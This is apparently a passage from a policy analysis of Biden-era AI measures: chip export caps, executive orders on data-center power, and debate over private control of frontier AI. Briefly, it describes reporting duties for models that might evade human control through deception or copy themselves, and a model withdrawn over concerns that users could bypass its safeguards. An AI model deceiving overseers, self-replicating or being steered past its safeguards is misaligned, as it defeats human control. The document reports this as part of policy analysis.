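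Sullivan accepted Labenz's conclusion, but it isn't clear that he agreed with the reason. He said nothing about self-improvement and talked instead about making enough electricity available at home. He had just argued that the country should not send future training runs abroad as it had sent past industries, an argument that could also be made about steel. But a ban on frontier training specifically makes more sense if the resulting models might be extraordinarily powerful. If he had cared only about dependence, a limit on the number of chips would have been enough.

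He didn't want to cut off the Gulf. He said he wanted the world to run on American chips and AI, and that he had supported partnerships with Emirati companies. He also said he would not blacklist countries for having governments that don't share American views on democracy.

### Objections

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as Commerce announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Chip designers and cloud companies then lobbied against it for months. They warned that customers who had to wait for American licenses would turn to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound, which cites The Register.

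The officials responded mostly by listing the exceptions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the press release that the controls would not stifle innovation or American technological leadership, and BIS pointed out that small orders, allied buyers and the chip supply chain needed no license. Harithas gives a better answer to the warning about China, at least for the near term. He judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing and could not fill the gap soon. That answer becomes less convincing every year, so it is much more reassuring to someone who thinks the next three years matter most.

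The rule also limited where cloud companies could build, but the industry as a whole was already within the required percentages. Harithas cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the United States and the listed allies combined. A company with ambitious plans in Malaysia or the Gulf might still have exceeded the limits. The largest American operators stood to gain an advantage because they could get one authorization for the whole world and already had much of the required security in place, while a local competitor needed approval country by country.

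The list of allies left out many friendly governments, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. Harithas singles out Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine, and expects them to resent their exclusion bitterly. He infers that officials looked for trustworthy export enforcement as well as loyalty. Malaysia had a different grievance, because it had built an economic plan around chips that it might no longer be able to buy. It had been on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

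These countries could double their caps by giving the United States security assurances, and their companies could apply to become approved operators. But the list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when BIS published it, so any government that wanted the higher cap still had to negotiate for it.

Harithas thinks countries would react to being told they may not try to build a frontier model, even if, as defenders of the caps could also argue, few of them were ever going to build one. He expected some capped countries to work together on a middling AI industry of their own and to favor open-weight models, which the rule didn't restrict. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were already publishing good ones, so a rule meant to keep the world on American AI could have pushed part of it toward Chinese AI. This seems to me the best of the objections, because it follows from the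 rule's own exemption and doesn't require Huawei to catch up.

### Withdrawal

Biden officials reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team about the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department ordered its staff not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the department's export control bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement. At the same time, Nextgov reports, Commerce issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The new officials still wanted to hold China back, but they objected to rationing chips to everyone else.

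The Trump administration focused more on selling American AI to other countries. Its July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, made it national policy to get American AI technology and standards adopted worldwide. Sullivan also wanted this, but with a limit on chip exports.

Commerce took much longer to get rid of the rule legally. It had described the repeal as "announced" in the web version of its press release and "initiated" in the PDF version, and later told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO decided in May 2026 that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that they had relied on a press release, that the Biden rule was still law, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

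The replacement rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026, "AI Action Plan Implementation", had been in White House review for only about two weeks, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau had earlier planned for it to rescind only "portions" of Biden's rule, so Trump's officials apparently meant to keep some of it then. Commerce formally repealed Biden's rule in November 2026, according to Gayed.

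Enforcement stopped before the compliance date, so no company had to obey the caps. Nobody found out whether the caps would have reduced smuggling, or whether Poland and India would have tolerated them.

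## Orders on power and data centers

Biden's officials wanted companies to train the best AI models in the United States or closely allied countries, and the diffusion rule would have made it hard to train them elsewhere. But American companies were struggling to get enough electricity to run their chips. On January 14, 2025, the day after the rule took effect, Biden signed an order that offered them federal land for data centers.

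### Why officials worried about electricity

Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the White House gave a lot of attention to electric power from late 2023 through most of 2024, "when it was clear this was going to be a bottleneck". He said the AI companies mostly told him that powerful AI was coming much sooner than he thought and that he should get ready. By his account, the closest they came to a specific request was to say that they would need a lot of energy, wanted to get it in the United States, and found that very hard.

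Companies that wanted help getting power had a reason to exaggerate how important their products would be, but officials had other evidence of the shortage. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), which came out on the same day as the order, reports that data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and that the Energy Department expected them to use 7% to 12% by 2028. Power projects that opened in 2023 had typically waited five years after asking to connect to the grid. A new transmission line and a full federal environmental review each took about four years, although a company could pursue both at once. But the big cloud companies were asking utilities for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years.

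On September 12, 2024, the White House brought the two sides together. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia came, as did executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and several power companies, according to the White House (2024) summary. Sullivan, Reed, Buchanan and Chhabra attended for the government, along with Biden's top economic and climate advisers. Afterward the White House announced a task force on AI data centers under the joint leadership of the National Economic Council, the NSC and Reed's office. (Biden's January order gives the announcement date as October 29, but on that day the task force was already meeting experts about software for the grid.)

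The other measures were modest. The Energy Department set up a team to tell developers about loans, grants and tax credits. It also offered advice on reusing closed coal plant sites, which already have grid connections. The Army Corps of Engineers agreed to look for existing general permits that could save data center developers from applying for individual ones.

Biden returned to the subject in the Memorandum that October, writing that the current approach to AI "depends heavily on computational resources". He told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers, clean power plants and transmission lines, but set no deadline.

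### Tens or even hundreds of gigawatts

Sullivan was much more definite in the speech that introduced the Memorandum. He said it was "for certain" that the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power to the grid" in the next few years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

This sounds like the view of someone who expected an explosion in AI, but a bank's forecast could justify it. The highest estimate in the White House assessment came from Wells Fargo, which expected AI to use 652 terawatt-hours of American electricity in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power:

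652,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 gigawatts

Wind and solar farms usually produce much less than their maximum output. If they average 30% of it, the country would need about 250 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity to supply 74 gigawatts. Sullivan could therefore have said "hundreds" without believing in AGI.

Sullivan's plans for electricity depended on rapid growth in AI, at the faster end of the range he had described. If AI had reached a plateau, as some of the experts he cited believed, companies would still have needed more power to run existing models for more customers, but probably not hundreds of gigawatts within a few years.

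### What the January order required

Executive Order 14141 appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find land they could lease to private companies, which would build, own and pay for the data centers. He gave them a tight schedule:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 28, 2025 | Each department identifies at least three sites |
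| March 31, 2025 | The departments invite bids, which close within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | The departments announce the winners |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue the permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | The winners start building |
| December 31, 2027 | The sites run at full capacity |

The departments had to identify the sites only "if possible", and the last three dates were goals. Biden had six days left in office, so every step fell to his successor.

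The order doesn't specify the data centers' size or total power, but the fact sheet that accompanies Biden's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) calls them "gigawatt-scale". The order required each site to be capable of developing a model about as good as the best in the world, or better, and required bidders to describe the training they planned to do there.

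Companies that won a lease would have to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, so they couldn't run on gas at night and make up for it by buying extra solar power at noon. Clean power included nuclear, geothermal, wind, solar and hydroelectric power, as well as fossil fuel plants that permanently captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

The security conditions covered buildings, computers, supply chains and model weights. Companies would have to disclose their investors, and the departments could restrict anyone they considered a security risk. The lease would also require companies to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, usually voluntary, to cooperate on evaluating models that they trained or ran at the site. Companies could avoid this requirement by building on private land. The government could use the models for national security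 at market rates or better.

### What a gigawatt means in chips

Suppose, as before, that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, about twice what the chip itself draws, to allow for servers, networking and cooling. A one-gigawatt site could then run:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714,000 H100s

That is more than fourteen times what the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary capped country import over three years. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips could do about 2.8 × 10^20 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlled models, in about four days.

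According to the Associated Press' *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), Chhabra said that by around 2028 developers would want training data centers of up to five gigawatts.

The growth in training compute implies a figure close to Chhabra's. If the largest training runs were around 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 and grew fourfold a year, they would reach 6.4 × 10^27 by the start of 2028. A one-gigawatt site full of H100s would need almost nine months for that run, and a five-gigawatt site would need 52 days. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would shorten both times. Chhabra's figure thus looks like a forecast of power demand that extends the existing trend.

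### Whether the dates imply powerful AI by 2027

An expectation of powerful AI by 2027 could explain the order's dates, but so could the companies' requests for power alone. The cloud companies wanted large connections within one to three years, and the order aimed to have its sites fully running in just under three. Demand was already visible in spending on data center construction, which had doubled in two years after adjusting for inflation.

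A data center that reaches full capacity on the last day of 2027 does most of its computing in 2028 and later. That is somewhat late for anyone who thought the contest would be over by 2027, although officials may have chosen the earliest date they considered possible. Parts of the order also have a much longer horizon. Biden asked for a list of ten federal sites where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, which would be an odd request if he expected AI to transform everything within three years.

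The security and evaluation conditions are better evidence that officials expected very capable models. If the government had leased land only to meet commercial demand, it would have had little reason to ask a government institute to evaluate the models its tenants developed. In the order, Biden said these measures were needed partly because of "the powerful capabilities that future frontier AI may possess". The word "may" makes this a planning assumption, and he gave no date for those capabilities.

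Other conditions suggest less urgency, because they would have made the work slower or more expensive. Biden wanted builders to pay prevailing wages and to buy an appropriate share of American-made chips where practicable. If suitable bids came in, at least one winner normally had to be a group of small or medium-sized organizations. The clean power rule would have been the hardest to meet, because new power projects were waiting about five years to connect to the grid. A government that believed its safety depended on getting AGI first, within two or three years, would have had good reason to let companies burn gas.

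The White House assessment gives an even more modest view of AI. It says that most economists expect AI to raise productivity by between 0.07% and 1.5% a year over the next decade, or 0.7% to 16% in total. A 16% gain would be a great success for an ordinary technology, but seems low if something like AGI arrives by January 2029. The Memorandum had directed the National Economic Council to coordinate this assessment, and the council's economists evidently saw no need to adopt Buchanan's forecast before recommending more power and faster permits.

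### Climate and the Gulf

Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that he saw a "double benefit" in building data centers in the United States. AI companies were generally willing to pay more for clean energy, so he hoped they would become early customers for technologies such as geothermal power and bring the cost down for everyone else. Biden aimed to eliminate pollution from electricity generation by 2035, and many new data centers would have made that much harder without a clean-power rule.

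The order would also have given companies an alternative to the Gulf. According to the assessment, other countries were offering power subsidies, money and exemptions from permits, and forecasters expected the data center markets in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to grow 15% to 25% a year until 2030. When Klein raised the prospect of model weights being stored in "Middle Eastern petrostates", Buchanan agreed that this was basically the reason for speeding up construction at home. AFP's *Biden issues order to boost AI infrastructure in US* (2025) reports that Navtej Dhillon, an economic adviser, made a similar argument about not letting critical technologies go overseas.

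The fact sheet calls AI "too important to be offshored", which an official could believe with or without expecting AGI.

### Objections

The most immediate objection was that the public would end up with higher energy costs, a complaint from civil society groups that FedScoop reported after the September meeting. Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and power plants across their customers, so a household can end up paying for equipment that a data center needs. Biden responded in the order by requiring developers on federal sites to pay for everything, including transmission upgrades, and by commissioning a study of how AI data centers affect electricity prices.

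Local grids were also under strain. Four fifths of American data centers were in 15 states, and Virginia's utilities already saw transmission bottlenecks slowing data centers. The order directed the departments toward sites near lines with spare capacity, away from places with persistently bad air, and close to communities that wanted a data center. It also required new clean power, so that data centers wouldn't take existing clean power and leave other customers with more coal and gas.

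These were good answers for the federal sites, but they didn't apply elsewhere. Six one-gigawatt sites would supply only about a twelfth of the 74 gigawatts in the Wells Fargo forecast. Companies could build the rest on private land, use gas power if the state allowed it, and pass on whatever costs the local regulator let them. The strict conditions might have encouraged this, since a company in a hurry could avoid them by not using federal land. The order tried to compensate with faster permits, but it's unclear whether companies would have thought those were worth the conditions.

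### What happened to the order and its sites

Trump left the order in place for six months. Buchanan noted in March 2025 that it was still in force and described the issue as bipartisan. In April the Energy Department said it had identified 16 possible sites on its land, according to MeriTalk, compared with the three Biden had asked for.

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence of his own order on data center permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He kept the offer of federal land but dropped the requirements for clean power, security standards and model evaluations. His order covers any AI data center that needs more than 100 megawatts, whether or not it can train a frontier model. He also promised faster reviews for gas turbines and coal equipment as well as nuclear and geothermal plants, and told the Commerce Department to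 offer financial support.

The next day the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that it might select partners by the end of 2025. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), it asked for proposals for three of the sites that September. It asked for proposals for Paducah in November.

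On July 20, 2026, the government picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data center with its own power supply, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). Nine days later, the Energy Department announced a partnership to build a data center campus on about 785 acres of leased land at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. Brookfield would develop the campus and NextEra Energy would supply the power. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) puts the price at $100 billion, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

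Paducah shows how much the clean power rule mattered. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that the plans include two gigawatts of new gas-fired generation and more than two and a half gigawatts of batteries. It adds that federal land lets developers avoid permitting fights and community backlash. If the gas plants ran constantly and emitted 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, typical for an efficient plant, they would emit about 7 million tons a year. Biden's order would have allowed them only if they captured at least 90% of that. The two administrations sound more alike on household bills, since the Department of Energy says the project will generate more power than it needs and sell the surplus to the regional grid. Kentucky's regulators still had to approve the power agreement.

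The Department of Energy declined the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, Pounds reported in August 2026 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Biden had allowed four months between identifying sites and choosing developers. Trump's Energy Department took about a year for the same step at Paducah and Savannah River, though it had far fewer conditions to negotiate. So Biden's schedule would probably have been too optimistic even if his party had kept the White House. Savannah River still had no lease more than six months after the date he had wanted construction to begin.

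## Concern that AI was being built outside government

Under the January 2025 order, the government would mainly have leased land for privately funded data centers. Sullivan and Buchanan both thought it historically unusual for a technology of such military importance to be developed with private money. They were glad that companies were paying, but they worried about what the government had lost by not funding the work itself.

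### What government money used to buy

Buchanan made the fullest version of the claim in December 2024, while still in office, when he told CSIS that frontier AI was the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. His list of earlier ones included nuclear weapons, space, radar, missiles, large-scale aviation, the early internet and the early microprocessor. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2025 that he could think of no other technology with such profound national security uses that the government "really had very little to do with".

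Neither Sullivan nor Buchanan wanted taxpayers to take over funding AI development. In his October 2024 speech, Sullivan called private innovation "America's special sauce". When Gregory Allen of CSIS mentioned that the largest AI providers planned to spend $300 billion on data centers and energy in 2025, Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?"

But Buchanan thought that paying for a technology had given the government two other things: an understanding of it and the power to shape it. He mentioned a third to The Ezra Klein Show, when Klein asked about hackers stealing from AI companies. A government program comes with security requirements, and AI had grown up without them. (Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes AI regulation, was rude about OpenAI's security too, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent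 of swiss cheese’*.)

A government that lacks experts, laws and security standards can acquire them later, but this usually takes years, so the concern depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. Washington would have an ordinary regulatory problem if it were thirty years away. But if something like AGI exists by January 2029, as Buchanan thought quite likely, officials may have to make their biggest decisions before they understand the technology or have any legal power over it. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that private leadership in AI was uncomfortable for someone who thinks about government policy, and that the wide range of predictions about the technology made it more so.

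### How well the history holds up

| Technology | Who paid for the decisive early work | Who controlled it afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The US government | The government, by law from 1946 |
| Spaceflight | Governments, through missile and space programs | Mostly governments, for decades |
| Internet | The Defense Department, whose first network began running in 1969 | Mostly companies, from the mid-1990s |
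| Microprocessor | Intel, for a Japanese calculator maker | Companies |
| Airplane | The Wright brothers, from their bicycle business | The brothers at first, then companies and armies |
| Today's AI models | Governments for much of the early science, companies for the large models | Companies |

Nuclear weapons and spaceflight fit the claim very well, but the internet fits only half of it. The Defense Department funded and understood the early network, yet this gave the government little say over social media forty years later, which Biden regretted.

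The microprocessor probably shouldn't be on Buchanan's list. Intel sold the first commercial one in 1971, after designing it for a desktop calculator. Buchanan may have been thinking of the integrated circuit. Private companies invented that too, but the military and the space program bought it in large numbers when few others could afford it.

The airplane is a better counterexample. The War Department funded a flying machine by the scientist Samuel Langley, but it crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew theirs, which they had paid for themselves. Buchanan's phrase "large-scale aviation" avoids this problem, since governments paid for much of aviation's later development. But in late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that AI was probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector. The airplane is a counterexample to that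 claim, since it came after the railroad. The western railroads also had government help, in the form of enormous land grants from Congress.

AI also owes a lot to public money. The US Navy funded the perceptron, a 1950s ancestor of today's neural networks, and Canadian public grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on them in Toronto. Sullivan acknowledged in his speech that the Defense Department and other agencies had funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century. Buchanan told CSIS that Pentagon officials who pointed this out were right.

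Buchanan and Collins gave the most defensible version of the claim that AI was being built outside government. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that AI has roots in government-funded science, but that scaling it up "has been essentially a private-sector activity". This is less striking than calling AI the first technology of its kind, but it is enough for their argument. Developers learn what a large model can do when they build and test it, and that is also when they have something worth stealing. The government had paid for much of the research that led to these models, but it wasn't present when companies trained them.

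Buchanan also told CSIS that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". Events in June 2026 suggest that he underestimated the government's power. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday. In between, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. Export law allows the department to impose a license requirement on a single company this way, without first writing a general rule. So the government could get a leading model withdrawn within days, even though it had not funded the model.

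The same episode supports Buchanan's point about understanding. Schneider reports that officials apparently acted because of a concern that users could get around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. If so, officials had the power to act but still depended partly on a company to tell them when to use it.

### Sullivan's "new model of relationship"

Sullivan sounded most troubled about private control in a phone interview with Axios three days before he left office. He said the government and AI companies would need "a new model of relationship" because of the "sheer capability in the hands of a private actor".

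He suggested it might be a mixture of regulation, other guardrails and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that", which he didn't define. He said some of the smartest people he knew were working on the question.

"More ambitious" could mean anything from a joint laboratory to nationalization. He may have meant something like the "Manhattan Project 2.0" that he and Feldman discussed in an essay a year later, but he didn't say so to Axios, and even in the essay he didn't say the country should start one.

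Three months before the interview, in an October speech announcing a policy, he had called the tension between companies' interests and the public's "healthy" and said the government was "fully capable" of managing it. He may have become more worried since then, or the change in tone may reflect the occasion, since officials don't usually dwell on unresolved questions in such speeches. By January he was leaving office, and Axios reported that he wanted to work on this problem in the private sector.

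Much of the interview's most dramatic language came from the reporters, who wrote of "potentially God-like powers" and said that staying ahead in AI made the Manhattan Project seem tiny. Sullivan told them, "I personally am not an AI doomer", meaning that he did not expect AI to end in catastrophe. He said the country could seize the opportunities of AI if it managed the risks.

His two positions are compatible. A national security advisor can be uneasy about a private company owning something that could help people build lethal weapons, even if he doesn't expect human extinction. But if he had expected AI to progress slowly, he would have had less reason to say the relationship between companies and the state had to change.

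### What companies had to report

The October 2023 order contained the administration's only compulsory measure of this kind for AI developers. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. This use of the law was somewhat awkward, because Congress wrote it during the Korean War to secure military supplies and Biden was using it to learn about products that companies were developing mainly for the public.

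Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. A company also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. In H100s, working with 16-bit numbers, that is:

10^20 ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 101,000 chips

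At 40% of its theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The government would therefore learn about both reportable models and the sites where a company could train one reasonably quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, no company had released a model above the threshold when Trump revoked the order. Officials had aimed the threshold at the next generation of models, and companies had to report their plans, which gave officials a chance to hear about those models early.

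The order is also better evidence than the Memorandum that officials had thought about losing control of AI. The models it covered included those that could evade human control through deception, and companies had to report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. But the order required only that companies provide information, so a company that reported an alarming result could still release the model.

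Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that this measure was the closest the administration came to regulating AI, and that it really applied only to the top couple of labs. Some chief executives estimated that complying took one day of an employee's work. Buchanan said the companies hadn't known the measure was coming and weren't all pleased, and he offered this as proof that they hadn't asked for it to keep out competitors. That is decent evidence that they hadn't asked for this particular measure, though one day's work wouldn't have kept out many competitors.

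The reporting duty also had a large gap, because testing was still voluntary and a company that ran fewer tests would have had less to report.

The AI Safety Institute was an attempt to learn more by offering companies something useful. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that it focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test systems before releasing them. Buchanan said in December 2024 that these included an OpenAI system released days earlier. He told Klein that the institute also had an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI.

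According to Buchanan, the companies' employees welcomed the help. They told him they knew some parts of AI safety well but had little expertise in others, such as how AI might affect biological risks. The government had long studied biology and could bring in specialists from the Energy and Defense departments. The institute had also hired Paul Christiano, who helped invent some of the basic techniques for training AI systems.

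The voluntary arrangements were a sensible way for the government to learn about the models without paying for them. But they gave officials almost no power to shape the models, because a company could decline to take part or ignore the results. Buchanan told Klein that Trump's team would have to decide whether to make the arrangements mandatory. In August 2026, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported that the Trump administration had invited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review its finished, still voluntary framework for submitting models to the government before release.

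### Marc Andreessen's account

Andreessen believes the Biden White House wanted much more than information. He runs a venture capital firm with Ben Horowitz, and says they met very senior White House staff in May 2024. In a clip that Klein played for Buchanan, Andreessen says the staff told them that in a second term Biden would make AI "only a function of two or three large companies", which the government would directly regulate and control. By his account, there would be no start-ups, and people would no longer be able to write AI code and release it on the internet.

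Andreessen had told the podcaster Joe Rogan a similar story soon after the 2024 election, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. In that version, the officials said the matter was "already finished". The following month he told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had flatly said not to fund AI start-ups, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). The accounts agree on the main point but differ on whether the officials were describing a plan for a second term or something they had already settled.

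TechCrunch said it didn't know whom Andreessen had met or how those people would remember the conversation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his side as saying they had met Sullivan, chief of staff Jeff Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, among others, but it doesn't connect any of the three to the alleged remarks.

Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. As he remembered it, Andreessen said a national security advisor should think about the dangers of AI but should also want AI applications around the world to run "on American rails" rather than another country's. Sullivan thought this was a very fair point.

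Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether the clip described their conversation accurately, Buchanan said only that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition, then defended the administration's record. He said that Biden's AI order had a lengthy section on competition and that the government's purchasing rules called for agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of companies. His answer is good evidence about policy, but weak evidence against claims about what someone may have said in a private meeting.

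Sam Altman of OpenAI also disputed the account, TechCrunch reported. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard such a plan. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies left under such a plan, so he had a reason to deny it, but he was also likely to have heard about it if it existed.

The administration's decisions on open-weight models are the best evidence against Andreessen's story. Buchanan told Klein that a government report published around July 2024, about two months after the alleged meeting, found no evidence yet to justify restricting these models. The diffusion rule later exempted them from its control on weights. Officials would be unlikely to publish that finding and write that exemption if they had already decided to stop people from releasing models on the internet. To ban start-ups, they would also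 have needed Congress to pass a law, since neither the reporting duty nor the AI Safety Institute gave them that power. Still, none of this shows for certain what Biden would have done in a second term.

Andreessen had an interest in the outcome because his firm had invested in AI start-ups including xAI, Mistral and Character.AI. He had also opposed AI regulation before the meeting, publishing a manifesto against it in June 2023. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reported that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and disclosed that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication. But his grievance predated Trump's win. Fortune (2024) reported that July that he and Horowitz were already giving AI as one of three main reasons for supporting Trump, along with taxes and cryptocurrency.

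David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). He added that the officials responsible had since joined Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. Sacks wasn't in the government in 2024, so his endorsement adds little to the evidence.

A misunderstanding seems more likely than either a settled plan or a complete invention. An official who believed in the scaling laws would have expected that only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, and might have said that the government would need to regulate them. An investor in start-ups could easily have heard this as a decision to get rid of everyone else. Klein suggested something similar, that the real disagreement was over whether the government would have to control the weights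 of the most powerful models. But one official may have said exactly what Andreessen remembers, without having the authority to carry it out.

### The bargain Buchanan and Collins proposed

In "The AI Grand Bargain", their late-2025 answer to the problem, Buchanan and Collins argued that leaving AI to private companies had worked well so far but was reaching its limits, because further progress depended on things only the government could provide or make easier.

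| What the government would do | What AI companies would do |
| --- | --- |
| Speed up approvals for power plants and grid connections | Pay for the new energy infrastructure |
| Let more foreign scientists and students come and stay | Help officials understand how the technology works |
| Share intelligence about hackers and help vet foreign staff | Meet strict security standards if they do national security work |
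| Buy frontier AI systems for defense and intelligence | Send experts to help agencies use them |
| Set testing standards | Keep testing models, and give the government early access |

They wrote that the United States had added almost no net new power from 2005 to 2020, and that China now produced more than twice as much electricity. A Georgetown study found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States had come from abroad, yet the Trump administration had announced a $100,000 fee for the visas skilled workers use most. They thought China had an advantage in the close ties between its AI industry and its security agencies, which had historically passed stolen American industrial secrets to Chinese companies.

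Buchanan and Collins told companies that working with the government is often profitable. They cited Ford, which built bombers in the Second World War, and the firms that helped with the Manhattan Project, "all of which profited". DuPont, one of those firms, agreed to work for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. It may have gained in other ways, but it is a poor example for companies that expect to make money.

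A bigger weakness is that the companies would give up less than the government. The companies already wanted electricity, foreign talent and government customers. In return, they would mostly do things they had already promised or could do voluntarily. The article doesn't explain what would happen if a company took the benefits and then refused to let the government test a model. Buchanan and Collins thought a catastrophic risk might require sweeping regulations, which would be a real sacrifice for the companies, but the article mentions these as a possible future response, not as one of the terms.

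They admitted that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", and expected both sides to keep renegotiating. They didn't want the strict control that the government had imposed on nuclear weapons. Their model was the American railroads of the 1800s, which companies mostly planned and built while the government organized land and permits and set safety rules. Sullivan and Buchanan had both used railroads as an example in office to argue that safety standards let a technology move faster.

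Railroads are a good example of safety rules helping an industry, but a discouraging one for anyone who thinks time is short. Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, more than sixty years after the first American passenger lines opened.

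## Whether the administration acted on its expectation

In a March 2025 interview with Buchanan, Ezra Klein struggled to understand why the White House hadn't done more if Buchanan thought time was short. Klein described a frustrating kind of conversation about AI policy, in which someone tells him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, he asks what the country should do about it, and "things get a little hazy". The Biden White House had restricted chip exports and made a few companies share their test results, but it had left almost everything else voluntary. Klein also saw no plan for people who might lose their jobs.

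### Klein's question about jobs

Klein told Buchanan on The Ezra Klein Show that he worried about 19-year-olds studying marketing. He thought AI could already do many marketing jobs perfectly well. Big firms might be slow to adopt it, but new ones could start with one person overseeing seven AI systems, and unemployment among marketing graduates might triple. He said the country had handled job losses from trade with China very badly, which was a large part of why Trump was president, and he wanted some ideas ready before AI caused similar losses.

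Buchanan agreed with most of this. He said he wasn't a labor economist but leaned toward expecting a large effect. He said the White House had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but officials knew the disruption wouldn't come during Biden's term. Any serious response would also have needed action from Congress, which he said was "just not in the cards at all". He therefore described the discussions as more of an "intellectual exercise" than a policy exercise. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and Buchanan conceded the point.

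Buchanan was largely right about Congress. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, and a president can't create a major new benefit for unemployed workers without money from Congress. But officials can write a plan without Congress and take some small steps with money they already have. According to HR Dive, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan directed the Labor Department to use available discretionary funds for "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI, though Klein and Buchanan both doubted that retraining was the answer. Buchanan's point about timing is weaker, because Biden was seeking a second term until July 2024.

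Buchanan also admitted that he didn't like the available answers. Some people in the technology industry favor a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but he thinks people need something to do each day that gives them meaning.

His broader defense was that someone can see a transformative technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said that officials should understand what a measure will do before they take it, and that chip controls were unusual because they were clearly worth having early. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too soon, but a poor one against contingency plans, since uncertainty about 2027 is a reason to have several rough plans.

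Klein thought the government was also unprepared for AI's benefits. He argued that if AI starts proposing many more promising drugs, slow testing on animals and people will delay them. Buchanan largely agreed, and said that officials had started to discuss clinical trials in 2023 and 2024. The health department launched a research program on using AI to predict a drug's safety and effectiveness before trials begin, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), but better predictions wouldn't by themselves make the trials faster.

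### What the White House did about workers

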